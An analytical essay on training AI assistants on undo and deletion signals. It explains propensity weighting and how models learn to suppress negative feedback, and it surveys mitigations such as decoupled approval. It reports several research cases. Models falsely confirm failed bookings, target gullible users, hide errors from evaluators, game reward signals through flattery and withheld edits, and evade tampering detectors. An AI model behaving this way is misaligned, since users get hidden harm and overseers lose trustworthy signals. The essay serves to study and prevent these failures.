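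Anthropic's promise about training is the most explicit of these. OpenAI promises to erase deleted chats but does not separately promise to leave them out of training. Legal disputes can interfere with erasure. After The New York Times obtained a court order affecting retention, OpenAI said it was taking steps to comply while challenging the order. Microsoft keeps Copilot conversations for 18 months and lets users delete them or opt out of training.

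Other chats are missing because users or employers chose privacy in advance. According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, the company trains on chats from personal plans by default, but not on temporary chats or, by default, on chats from business accounts. Anthropic likewise does not use Incognito chats to improve Claude. People probably choose these modes more often for sensitive subjects, so the remaining data will contain fewer of the mistakes assistants make on those subjects.

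OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains that if a user presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the whole conversation may be used for training, even if the user has opted out. An opted-out user who has the same opinion of the answer but only asks for another one contributes no training data.

Excluding deleted chats can make an assistant look better than it is. Suppose people have 1,000 conversations about a medical condition, and 100 of them contain bad advice. Users delete 40 of these, along with 60 of the other 900. That leaves 900 conversations, 60 of which contain bad advice, so the error rate appears to be 6.7% instead of 10%. Some of the deleted chats may have contained the advice that upset people most, and a developer who never sees those chats can't train the assistant to stop giving it.

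But using deletion as a label would mean training on text because a user asked for it to be forgotten. Recording only that a deletion happened would not be enough, since a reward model needs the text of an answer to learn what was wrong with it. That text might include the private details that led the user to delete it, and users who discovered the practice might confide less or stop deleting things. The benefit would also be small if, as the research on social media suggests, most deletions have little to do with quality.

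Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances, such as when they withdraw consent and the company has no other legal basis for using the data, or when they object to its use and the company has no overriding legitimate grounds to continue. Exceptions include data needed for a legal claim. Google gives "legitimate interests" as its legal basis for using chats to improve its models, and tells users that they may have the right to object. Anthropic says that users can object or ask for deletion, but that these rights are limited and that acting on such requests can be complex for training data.

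The 2016 GDPR has no specific rule on whether pressing delete in a chat app counts as a request for erasure, or on what a company should do about a model that has already learned from the chat. A developer can avoid relying on an uncertain interpretation by excluding deleted chats from training and asking users, before they delete a chat, whether they want to report a bad answer. The reports would still be a biased sample because they would come only from people willing to share the conversation, but those people would have agreed to provide them.

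### Weighting rare reversals more heavily

Inverse propensity weighting can correct some of these biases. It weights each recorded event by 1 divided by its propensity, which is the probability that the event appears in the record. Suppose an assistant makes 100 visible errors and 100 hidden ones, and users reverse every error they notice. An error's propensity then equals q, the probability that a user notices it.

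| | Visible errors | Hidden errors |
|---|---|---|
| Number of errors | 100 | 100 |
| Noticing probability (q) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Expected reversals | 90 | 10 |
| Weight of each reversal (1/q) | 1.11 | 10 |
| Weighted total | 100 | 100 |
| Typical random variation in the total | ±3 | ±30 |

Without weights, 90% of the penalties would concern visible errors, and training would do little to reduce the hidden ones. Weighting each recorded error by 1/q, where q is its probability of entering the record, corrects this imbalance because every error then contributes q × 1/q, or 1, on average.

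The disadvantage is high variance. The number of hidden errors that users notice will typically vary by about 3 in either direction, since √(100 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 3. Each one counts as ten, so the weighted total could easily be 70 or 130. A single accidental undo in the hidden category would also count as ten. With 10,000 errors of each kind, the typical variation in the hidden total would shrink from 30% to 3%. More data can therefore reduce this noise, although it could not have reduced the bias that the method removes.

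That exchange may not be worthwhile with small datasets. In the search experiments, the uncorrected system did better than the corrected one when there were few clicks. Joachims and colleagues reduced the problem by setting a minimum propensity. With a minimum of 0.2, each hidden reversal counts as five and the total is about 50, with a typical variation of 15. That total is too low, but it is more stable and still closer to 100 than the unweighted count of 10.

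They also found that overestimating a small propensity is safer than underestimating it. If q is really 0.1, setting it to 0.2 gives the same total of 50, whereas setting it to 0.02 gives 500, and a few hidden errors would dominate the training.

### When weighting fails

Weighting can't recover errors that have no chance of being recorded. If an assistant leaves 100 important clauses out of contract summaries and nobody notices, there are no reversals to weight. The same applies to mistakes in chats that the developer excluded from the data.

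A developer can also undercount errors by using q when some users notice an error but don't reverse it. If half of those who notice a hidden error fix it by hand or leave, the record contains only five reversals. Dividing five by 0.1 gives an estimate of 50 errors, half the true number. The right propensity is the probability of a recorded reversal, which is 0.05 here.

Feedback can also mislead when the chance of receiving it depends on how good the answer was. Suppose 60 of 100 answers on some topic are good, and that 5% of satisfied users and 25% of dissatisfied users rate them. The developer receives 3 positive ratings and 10 negative ones, so 23% are positive. Dividing both counts by the overall response rate of 13% doesn't change that share. Weighting by topic corrects for some topics attracting more feedback than others, but not for dissatisfied users responding more often within a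 topic.

Morandi and Viswanathan measured this effect by simulating feedback on about 10,000 answers, 62.5% of which were good according to GPT-4's scores. When response rates depended only on the topic, weighting gave an estimate within 0.2 percentage points of that figure. When dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to respond as satisfied ones, the estimate from raw feedback was 26%, and weighting raised it only to 38%.

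They got closer, at 55%, by adding assumptions about how often satisfied users respond and how much more often dissatisfied users do. The 95% interval still ran from 38% to 72%. The same assumptions caused an error of 12.5 points in the test where satisfaction didn't affect response rates, so correcting for a bias that isn't there can make an estimate worse.

Training a reward model with weighting also requires a sensible way to handle responses that receive no feedback. Wang and colleagues simulated missing feedback in three datasets and measured how much of the variation in true preferences each reward model explained. On the HelpSteer dataset, a model trained with a standard form of propensity weighting explained 5.5%, while a model with no correction explained 11.8%. The weighted model still treated every response without positive feedback as bad. Wang and colleagues' own method, which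 allows for satisfied users who give no feedback, explained 31.1%.

None of these methods can estimate the propensity q from reversals alone. Ten reversals could come from 100 errors that users notice 10% of the time or from ten errors that they always notice. The developer also needs reviewers to audit a random sample of actions, including those that users kept. Suppose they find 20 hidden errors, two of which users reversed. The estimate of q is 0.1, but with so few errors the 95% interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.30, and the appropriate weight could be anywhere from 3 to 36.

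Researchers can also measure how often people notice errors by planting known ones. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave programmers a coding agent that produced correct code, code with a defect that passed the automatic checks, or code that visibly failed them. They recorded where participants looked, what they did, and whether they detected and fixed each defect. Because the researchers know where they put the defects, they can tell which ones people missed. But participants who know that sensors are tracking their eyes and pulse may check code more carefully than they would at work, in which case the experiment would overestimate q.

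## How a model can learn to suppress the signal

Planted errors can show how often users notice an assistant's mistakes today, but the estimate may stop being accurate if the developer then trains the assistant on reversals, because training can change q. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward in ways that don't serve its purpose. If a model is rewarded for a low reversal rate, it can hack the reward through signal suppression, which means reducing reversals without reducing users' regret.

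### What the reversal rate rewards

The table shows how the reversal rate for the wrong figure deep inside a report responds to different changes, starting from h = 3, c = 1, q = 0.3, β = 1 and no false alarms. The last column gives the average loss per user, counting c for those who reverse the action and h for those who don't.

| What changes | Reversal rate | Average loss to the user |
|---|---|---|
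| Nothing | 26% | 2.5 |
| The error becomes less harmful (h = 1) | 15% | 1.0 |
| The error disappears (h = 0) | 8% | 0.1 |
| Reversing becomes more costly (c = 3) | 15% | 3.0 |
| Users notice the error less often (q = 0.1) | 9% | 2.8 |

The model gets the same reward for making the error less harmful as for making it harder to reverse, because the formula contains only the difference h − c. Yet the first change helps the user and the second hurts them. The model also gets nearly as much reward for hiding the error as for removing it, although hiding it leaves the user slightly worse off than before.

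The comparison is even worse for small improvements. Reducing the harm by a third, from 3 to 2, lowers the reversal rate from 26% to 22%, while reducing q by a third lowers it to 18%. Nearly everyone who notices a serious error reverses it, so making the error slightly less serious changes few decisions. Training adjusts a model in small steps, and for serious errors the steps that reduce reversals most are those that make the error harder to see.

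### Routes to a lower rate

An assistant can lower q by moving the wrong figure to an appendix, discarding an error message or leaving a failed step out of its summary. It can also reassure users who have already noticed something. People decide whether to reverse an action based on how harmful they believe it is. If a confident explanation lowers their estimate of the harm from 3 to 1, the reversal rate falls to 15%, although the actual harm is still 3.

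A bad change is harder to undo when the assistant combines it with others that the user wants to keep, because undo would remove both. A coding agent could also make undoing harder by changing files through shell commands, because Claude Code's rewind feature does not cover changes made that way.

Delaying the discovery of a problem suppresses the signal because q includes only the users who notice the problem while the developer can still log a reversal. If half of them noticed only after the observation window closed, q would fall to 0.15 and the rate to 13%. A program that runs correctly today but fails at the end of the month would have this effect.

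An assistant can also reduce reversals by doing less. If it makes edits in half as many conversations, it will get about half as many reversals per conversation. This is an improvement if users did not want the missing edits, as with many of the suggestions that Cursor's Tab model learned to withhold, but it is signal suppression if users did want them.

Finally, an assistant can treat users differently according to how likely they are to object. Suppose that a fifth of users check everything (q = 0.9) and the others seldom look (q = 0.15), which keeps the average at 0.3. If the assistant gives the correct figure only to those who check, four users in five still get the wrong one, but the reversal rate falls from 26% to 15%. That is 60% of the reduction that correcting the figure for everyone would achieve.

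A model can learn to suppress the signal without intending to, because its outputs vary partly at random and training makes those followed by few reversals more likely. If some drafts happen to bury a wrong figure and users undo them less often, training will reinforce burying errors. It will also reinforce drafts with the right figure, so the outcome depends partly on how often the model produces each kind.

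### Deceptive inflation

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when the people giving feedback can see only part of what an assistant does. In one example, an agent installs a graphics driver and then CUDA, a package for running computations on graphics cards, and a human evaluator reads a log of the results. If the agent adds an instruction that discards error messages and the CUDA installation fails, the log contains nothing about CUDA, so the evaluator can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never attempted the installation.

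Whether the agent scores better by hiding the failure depends on how strongly the evaluator suspects one. As an invented example, suppose not attempting the installation is worth 0, a visible failure −1 and a hidden failure −3, because the user will discover it later at a worse time. An evaluator who thinks a silent log hides a failure with probability p will value the log at −3p, which is better than −1 whenever p is below one third. If p = 0.1, the evaluator values a hidden failure at −0.3, overestimating it by 2.7. A successful installation looks the same in the log whether or not the agent discards errors, so the agent loses nothing by always discarding them.

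Lang and colleagues give this a general definition. Let G be the true value of everything that happened, and let G_obs be the value that the evaluator would infer from what they can see. The overestimation error is

E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G).

One policy exhibits deceptive inflation relative to another if people overestimate it more (a higher average E⁺) and it looks better to them (a higher average G_obs). The definition does not refer to the model's goals or beliefs.

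They also define an opposite failure, overjustification, in which an agent gives up some true value to stop people from underestimating its work. In their example, installing another package successfully normally produces no message. If the evaluator is too suspicious of silence, the agent learns to print a long log that the evaluator would rather not read. An assistant trained on undo could learn to explain every harmless change at length, because some users would otherwise undo those changes by mistake.

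Lang and colleagues prove that these failures are unavoidable under certain conditions. They assume that what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees. A policy that is best according to the feedback but not in truth must then exhibit deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to a policy that is best in truth but not according to the feedback. The result covers DPO as well as training with a separate reward model. In small simulations of the CUDA example, training switched from hiding errors to ordinary logging at the level of suspicion that the theory predicted.

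The theorem does not apply if the best policy also scores best on the feedback. An agent that can always install CUDA correctly gains nothing by hiding errors. The incentive to hide errors is therefore likely strongest on tasks the agent can't do well.

The proof also assumes that the evaluator does not know exactly how the agent tends to behave. Lang and colleagues show that the discrepancy would disappear for a perfectly rational evaluator who did know. Real users can get closer to this by learning to distrust silent logs, but they first have to discover that they wrongly trusted one.

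### Composer's broken calls and clarifying questions

No published experiment appears to have used undo rate as an assistant's training reward and then measured regret separately. The closest case is Cursor's live training of Composer on users' responses. Jackson and colleagues report that each five-hour cycle uses billions of tokens of interactions with the current version, and that Cursor tests the updated model for significant regressions before releasing it.

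That schedule is unusually fast. *The Verification Horizon* describes coding agents' use of user feedback as still largely passive and offline, with developers extracting signals from old logs for later training. Jackson and colleagues prefer fresh data partly because data from older versions of the model would make it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. But frequent updates let a model exploit a flaw in the reward within days.

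Cursor originally discarded any training example in which Composer made an invalid tool call, the formatted instruction an agent uses to read files or run commands. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by including invalid calls as negative examples.

A simpler process could produce the broken calls that Jackson and colleagues describe as deliberate. Each failed attempt at a difficult task makes similar attempts less likely, and the lost probability has to go to other outputs. Training never made broken calls less likely, though they were also failures, so they could become more common without the model planning to escape punishment.

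In the other exploit, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on its edits, and it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward function, the incentive to ask never reversed, and the editing rate fell steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate.

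The example reward for Cursor's Tab model shows why such an incentive is hard to set correctly. It gives zero for showing nothing, which is reasonable because showing nothing requires nothing from the user. Suppose that Composer's question also earned zero, while an edit earned 1 if the user kept it and −1 if they rejected it. An edit with a 40% chance of success would earn −0.2 on average, so the model would earn more by asking. The user might prefer to try the edit, especially if rejecting it took one key press. A reward of zero for asking doesn't account for the time the user would spend answering.

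Withholding edits can also improve the measures a developer uses to check training. In Cursor's live comparison, Composer's edits persisted slightly more often after training, and users complained slightly less. Suppose a model makes 60 safe edits, of which 90% persist, and 40 risky ones, of which half persist. Overall, 74% persist. If the model stops making half of the risky edits, the share that persists rises to 80%, although no edit has improved and users have lost ten they would have kept. Jackson and colleagues do not say whether the drop in editing affected their comparison.

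Composer is the most direct evidence of the problem because both exploits suppressed a negative signal in a real product trained on real users' responses. It is still limited evidence about reversals, because Jackson and colleagues do not name undo as part of the reward. Composer also avoided the penalty by not completing risky work, and nothing in their account suggests that it hid mistakes in completed work.

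### Simulated users and false bookings

A 2024 experiment did produce concealment. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on positive and negative ratings from users played by other language models. After each round of training with KTO, they collected ratings of the new version and trained it again.

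In one set of conversations, users asked the assistant to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error. Users could not see the error and tended to rate the assistant badly if it mentioned one. The assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In other conversations, it tried to talk the user out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. It also sometimes carried on as if it had never tried the tool.

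These behaviours suppress a negative signal in two ways. A false confirmation hides the failure, while talking the user out of the trip removes the request that the assistant could not fulfil. A real traveller would probably discover that the confirmation was false, but perhaps only at the airport, long after rating the conversation. Someone who decided not to travel might never know that the tool had failed.

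Williams and colleagues tried to prevent this by using another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, the filter could stop the assistant from learning to lie about bookings, but the assistant then learned to discourage users from booking. This was harder for the filter to detect, because warning a user about the weather can be good advice.

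The researchers also tested whether a model would single out users who reward bad advice. In these conversations, users described temptations such as taking drugs or stealing. Some rated encouragement highly, while the rest preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and encourage them, while behaving appropriately with almost everyone else. It did so even when that information did not describe them as gullible.

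That result shows a model gaming a positive signal, the approval of those users. But the same ability to recognise users could help a model avoid reversals by giving its worst work to people who never check it. General testing could also easily miss the problem. When 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the trained model scored about the same as the original on standard tests of flattery and toxic language.

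Reading the model's reasoning would not have been a reliable safeguard either. When Williams and colleagues let the trained model write private notes before answering, it almost always used them to justify harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often described manipulating people for those people's own benefit. The researchers call this motivated reasoning induced by reinforcement learning, and warn that such notes may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

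The experiment shows that training on flawed feedback can produce these behaviours, but we can't infer from it how common they would be in a product. The users were simulated, the researchers chose situations where they expected trouble, and the booking tool failed every time, so the assistant could never earn a good rating by succeeding. They found similar problems in the Gemma-2 models, but those models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters, are much weaker than current assistants.

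In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), human evaluators judged a model's answers to questions and its computer programs. Training with an imperfect reward taught the model to persuade evaluators even when it was wrong. When the researchers instead rewarded only correct answers, or programs that passed every test, human approval and the share of wrong work that evaluators accepted both rose much less. The explanations this model gave for its answers to questions were often so unconvincing that evaluators marked themselves as unsure. This supports the idea that the choice of reward can lead a model to reassure people. The study did not test whether people reversed anything, so its evidence is about gaming positive judgements.

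### Goodbyes, emojis and flattery

Positive signals provide more evidence from real products. A model that seeks approval can exploit the same gap between users' logged actions and what benefits them, even if it doesn't hide mistakes. When Han and colleagues trained models on heart reactions, this gap widened as the signal got more weight. The table compares the versions in their live test. Helpfulness is the average score from a separate reward model, measured outside the live test.

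| Weight on hearts | Heart reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to receive one. The version with the most weight on hearts overused phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" and sometimes said goodbye turn after turn. In one example, the heart model gave a high score to a reply that answered a user's greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

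The goodbyes probably explain little of the 28% gain in hearts, though they were the most visible symptom. The baseline received about 100 hearts per 100,000 replies, and the most heavily trained version received about 128. The trained version wrote "bye" in about 2,100 more replies per 100,000. If each of those replies was twice as likely as usual to receive a heart, they would add only about two hearts per 100,000. Han and colleagues found that the main change was a more cheerful tone. Some users may have genuinely preferred this, so a developer can't subtract the obvious exploits and assume that the rest of the gain is all improvement or all exploitation.

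The reward model had looked reliable before the training. Its scores had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts across ten earlier versions of the assistant, but Meta had not trained any of those versions directly to receive hearts. A measure that predicts users' reactions well among such models can stop being a good guide to quality once developers train a model to optimize it. The same could happen to a reversal rate that tracks regret well in historical logs.

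Meta responded by comparing different weights and favouring the moderate version, in which the researchers did not see repeated goodbyes. Han and colleagues acknowledge that they have not solved the underlying problem. A premature goodbye might work even better for an assistant trained to avoid complaints, because a user who leaves doesn't send another message that could contain one.

Nie and colleagues later concluded that models predicting users' behaviour were unsuitable for direct reinforcement learning in Meta's character chatbots. Users often gave a thumbs-up to a concrete answer but not to the clarifying question that came before it, so the models scored long answers above clarifying questions. They also gave flattery high scores, because users tended to give a thumbs-up near the end of a conversation, when people exchange thanks and good wishes.

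Composer's training made questions too common because the model could avoid a penalty by asking one. A thumbs-up reward, as used for Meta's chatbots, would have the opposite effect because a question delays the answer that might earn approval, and neither reward measured whether the user needed to be asked.

Nie and colleagues also report that a reward model trained on user traffic rated version 12's replies higher over 70% of the time, but engagement fell in the live test. The replies also contained far more emojis. Meta then tried to keep later versions from winning by such large margins. This is an example of gaming a positive signal, with engagement as the independent check. Engagement can also rise for reasons that users regret, so that check would not catch every exploit.

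OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter users more, shows how live tests can miss the problem. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model began to validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act impulsively. The company believes that several changes, including a new reward based on users' ratings, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

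Before the release, some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly wrong. But OpenAI's other evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users seemed to like the new version in live tests, so the company released it. The live tests relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If training had taught the model to win immediate approval, tests based partly on immediate approval could hardly have revealed the problem. In an earlier account of the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

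The update was probably a case of a model gaming a positive signal. OpenAI had combined several changes and could not trace the flattery to the ratings alone. It also found that users' saved memories sometimes made the flattery worse. Neither account shows that the model hid errors or discouraged people from reversing its actions.

### Acting without telling the user

An undo function helps only if users know there is something to undo. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on requests that might fit more than one record. In one test, a user asks the agent to cancel Sophia Silva's flight reservation, and the search displays one reservation but reports that two match. Under the paper's standard, the agent may cancel if it has established that only one reservation fits, if the user has settled the question, or if it tells the user about the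 doubt while the cancellation can still be undone.

In one part of the study, 13 agents had an action that could be undone and a tool for restoring the record. Agents that had held back when the action was irreversible now tended to act more. In one version of the task, four of them acted 21 to 44 percentage points more often. Yet of the 12 agents that acted when the search reported a second match, 11 told the user about that match in no more than half of those cases.

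An agent can reasonably act more freely when mistakes are easy to repair, but the user has to know that a repair may be necessary. In the wrong-figure example, making reversal effortless (c = 0) would raise the reversal rate only from 26% to 29%. If the agent's silence also halved q, the rate would fall to 14%. A developer who added an undo button could then see fewer reversals and wrongly conclude that the agent had improved.

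Zhao and colleagues did not trace this behaviour to training on user feedback, so it is evidence that agents fail to disclose doubts, but not that they have learned to suppress reversals. The result may also be out of date for the strongest models. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra were not included in the undo test, but in the main tests they always opened a second record when a search reported one, and never went ahead with the action.

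Even careful agents can make mistakes that the user cannot notice. Zhao and colleagues also added a second customer with the same name and postal code to a simulated shop, whose search tool returned only the first match. When the wrong customer came first, 13 earlier agents changed or charged the wrong account in 23% of conversations. In about four-fifths of those cases, they had not questioned whether they had the right account. The person most directly harmed was not in the conversation and could not object. A reward based on the requester's reversals could miss this harm even if the agent did nothing to conceal it.

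Training can also teach agents to act without giving users a chance to object. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) describes agents trained on retail tasks with a reward based only on the final state of the database. Agents that had practised with ideal simulated users learned to go ahead even when the user had not confirmed. The reward gave no credit for obtaining permission, so agents could skip it without penalty as long as the database ended up correct. They learned this behaviour from a reward based on outcomes, not on users' reversals.

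There is less evidence that a model can learn to make its changes harder to undo. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one habit that could have this effect. During reinforcement learning on simulated coding tasks, the model sometimes began to use only the terminal, and Cursor added rewards to correct such behaviour when necessary. The habit did not arise from users' feedback, so it was not signal suppression. But if a product's rewind function does not undo changes made through the terminal, users would have to repair more of such an agent's work by hand. If the developer rewarded low rewind rates, training could reinforce the habit.

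### Whether real users expose the cheating

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, because there may be flaws in how the company collects data, turns it into signals or calculates rewards. But they argue that cheating is also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get something done and are less forgiving, so each attempted exploit becomes a kind of bug report. They add that if the reward captures what users want, increasing it must produce a better model.

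The last point is true by definition, but the question is whether a reward based on reversals captures what users want. The rest of the argument is strongest when somebody can see the behaviour. OpenAI decided to withdraw its flattering update within days, partly because of user feedback. The reward was encouraging Composer to make fewer edits, but Cursor could see this happening because it monitored the editing rate separately.

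Users won't undo an error if they don't notice it or if the assistant has persuaded them that it is harmless. Even when an error makes them unhappy, they may live with it because fixing it would take longer, leaving no reversal in the log. Developers might find some of these cases by also looking at complaints, but a model trained to reduce complaints would have an incentive to prevent those too.

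Delay creates a different problem. Jackson and colleagues say Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. If a user discovers a bug 30 days after the edit, the model may have been updated as many as 144 times since. Even if the user complains, the company would have to trace the complaint to that edit before it could correct the reward.

Targeting also weakens the protection of having many users. If a model does careless work only for people who rarely object, adding more of those people to a live test will not produce the missing objections. Users who do check may report, accurately, that the assistant works well for them.

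Cursor expects agents to work for longer in the background and users to return every few hours or less often. Jackson and colleagues argue that feedback will become less frequent but clearer, because users will judge a complete result. That should help with failures that are obvious in the finished program. But someone who reviews several hours of work at once is less likely to notice each mistake, so q could fall as tasks get longer, even if the model has not learned to avoid reversals.

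## Training designs that make suppression harder

Cursor and Meta changed their training after noticing something odd, such as a falling editing rate or a chatbot that kept saying goodbye. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of repair patching and points out that it works only when somebody can detect the bad behaviour. Signal suppression is hard to patch because it removes some of the evidence that would make a developer look for it. Other designs try to prevent it by giving the model less to gain from a low reversal rate, or by making the rate harder to lower without doing better work.

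### Keeping reversals out of the reward

A developer can collect reversals without training on them. Reviewers can use undos to choose which edits to examine, and the developer can compare undo rates when deciding whether to release a new version. The assistant trains on something else, such as whether its code passes tests, so it gets no direct reward for preventing undos.

A detector that works well for checking agents can become less reliable when it is used to train them. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) had agents collect apples in a simulated 3D world that recorded each reward as the distance between two blocks. The agents could raise the recorded reward by moving the blocks, and one trained with standard reinforcement learning did so in 78% of episodes. The researchers then built a detector, which flagged 98%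 of such an agent's episodes. But a new agent trained with a penalty for being caught learned to move each block a little at a time. It tampered in 84% of episodes and escaped detection in 46%.

The same detector would have exposed the original agent if it had been used as a test before release. An undo rate is likewise more trustworthy if the model has not been trained to lower it. A developer who trains 20 versions and always releases the one with the fewest undos will still tend to favour any version that happens to hide its mistakes. This selection pressure is much weaker than that of training, which adjusts the model after every batch of data.

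Removing undo from the reward may not remove its influence on training. Suppose a coding agent earns a reward for each test the project passes at the end of a session. If the user undoes a working change, some tests fail and the agent loses reward, so training could still favour changes that are hard to undo.

Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), analyse this problem for robots that people sometimes have to stop. In their example, a robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, somebody has to shut the robot down outside and bring it in, so it earns nothing. A trip outside is therefore worth 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay inside, although its owner still considers carrying more important.

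A learning method is safely interruptible if interruptions do not change what the agent eventually learns to do. The agent should learn the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again, so it has no reason to avoid or seek interruptions.

Whether a method has this property can depend on a single term. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods that estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After each action, they move the estimate towards these targets:

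Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′, a_next)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state and γ discounts later rewards. Q-learning uses the best action available in the new state, even if somebody is about to force the robot to do something else. Sarsa uses the action that comes next, so a forced shutdown lowers its estimate of the value of going outside. Orseau and Armstrong make Sarsa safe by replacing the forced action in this formula with one drawn from the robot's own policy. Their proofs also require interruptions to leave the robot enough opportunities to explore.

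These results do not transfer directly to language models, which developers usually train by adjusting the policy itself. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether such methods can easily be made safe, and *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) lists policy gradient, the basic method of this kind, as unsafe without modification. Developers also cannot simply discard every interrupted session. If users stop most risky edits that are going wrong, most of the risky edits left in the data will be ones that went well, and the model will learn to make more risky edits.

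Safe interruptibility also discards the information in interruptions. It assumes that the designer has already chosen the right reward, so the agent doesn't need to learn from being interrupted. The robots that Luo and colleagues trained, by contrast, learned from human takeovers. If an assistant's reward doesn't penalize some kind of mistake, users could undo that mistake repeatedly without changing the assistant. A developer would have to study the undos and correct the reward. The assistant could still learn to hide mistakes if hiding them increased another part of its reward, such as user ratings.

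### Asking about an action the assistant did not take

Decoupled approval keeps users' judgements in the training but makes them harder for the assistant to influence. Uesato and colleagues achieve this by asking for feedback on a different action from the one the agent has just taken. Applied to a writing assistant with an undo button, their policy-gradient algorithm would work as follows:

1. The assistant receives a document and a request, which together form the state s.
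2. It samples two edits independently from its current policy π. Edit a is the one it will make, and edit k is the one the user will judge.
3. It makes edit a. The user can undo this edit as usual, but the undo plays no part in training.
4. The program shows edit k as a preview and asks how good it would have been. The recorded answer is d = δ(s, k) + b, where δ(s, k) is the user's real approval of k and b is any bias that edit a has introduced.
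5. Training changes the model's parameters by α · d · ∇ log π(k|s). The last factor is the direction that makes edit k more likely, and α sets the size of the step. Edit a gets no credit.

Suppose the assistant can make a careful edit, which users would rate 6 out of 10, or a careless one, which they would rate 3. The careless edit comes with a cheerful notice that leads users to add 4 points to whatever they rate next. The assistant currently makes each kind of edit half the time.

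| Average rating | Careful edit | Careless edit |
|---|---|---|
| Without any bias | 6 | 3 |
| Users rate the edit that the assistant made | 6 | 7 |
| Users rate the separately sampled edit | 8 | 5 |

When users rate the edit that the assistant made, the careless edit scores higher because the notice raises only its own rating. When they rate a separately sampled edit, the notice raises both averages by 2 points and the careful edit keeps its lead. In general, b does not depend on which k the assistant happened to sample, so its expected contribution to the update is

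E[b · ∇ log π(k|s)] = E[b] · E[∇ log π(k|s)] = 0.

The second factor is zero because the probabilities of all possible edits must add up to 1, so they cannot all rise together.

In the apple-collecting experiment, the decoupled version of this algorithm tampered in 6% of episodes, the same rate as an agent whose rewards had no connection to the blocks, so the remaining cases may have been accidents. It also collected nearly as much real reward, 13.7 compared with 14.8. An otherwise identical agent that received approval for its own actions tampered in 18% of episodes. Using approval of individual actions therefore accounted for most of the drop from 78%, and decoupling accounted for the rest. Uesato and colleagues warn that this split probably depends on the task.

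The approver in these experiments was a program that had learned from the true rewards, and training took about 100 million steps. Human approval would be much more expensive. Ordinary undos could not provide this approval, because people can only undo edits the assistant has already made. The developer would have to interrupt users to ask about hypothetical edits, which are harder to judge because users must imagine the results.

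The proof requires any bias to affect all possible edits equally. A notice telling users that short rewrites are best would break this condition. Uesato and colleagues call actions that raise approval specifically for themselves "self-aggrandizing". The method also assumes accurate approval, so it doesn't help if the user overlooks a wrong figure in the preview of edit k.

### Holding the user's attention fixed

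*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) treats decoupled approval as one case of a more general method. The designer first identifies any "delicate" part of the world, one that is easy to manipulate and hard to write a reward for. Training then rewards each action for what it would have achieved if the delicate part had developed as it would under some default action.

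In their simplest example, an agent tries to reach an ice cream. The long route earns 1 because the ice cream melts on the way. The short route earns 10, but a person is standing in the way. An ordinary agent learns to push the person into the river and take the short route. If the designers treat the person's position as the delicate part, they calculate the reward for each route as if the person were still standing there. Pushing the person away then gains nothing, so the agent takes the long route.

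For undo, the delicate part could be users' attention and the difficulty of reversing a change. A developer could replace the observed reversal rate with

score = q₀ × σ(β(h − c₀)),

where q₀ and c₀ are the noticing probability and reversal cost that would have followed a plainly reported edit. In the earlier example of a wrong figure in a report, hiding the error lowered the reversal rate from 26% to 9%. With q₀ fixed at 0.3, the score stays at 26% however well the assistant hides the figure, but falls to 8% if the assistant corrects it.

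This score is difficult to calculate because the log records only what users did after the edit they received, and a drop to 9% could mean that h fell or that q fell. Propensity weighting has the same problem. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt calculate these effects in simulations because, they explain, experiments generally cannot measure them beyond a single step without further assumptions. A developer would need to simulate how users notice mistakes, and errors in the simulation could give the assistant new ways to raise its score.

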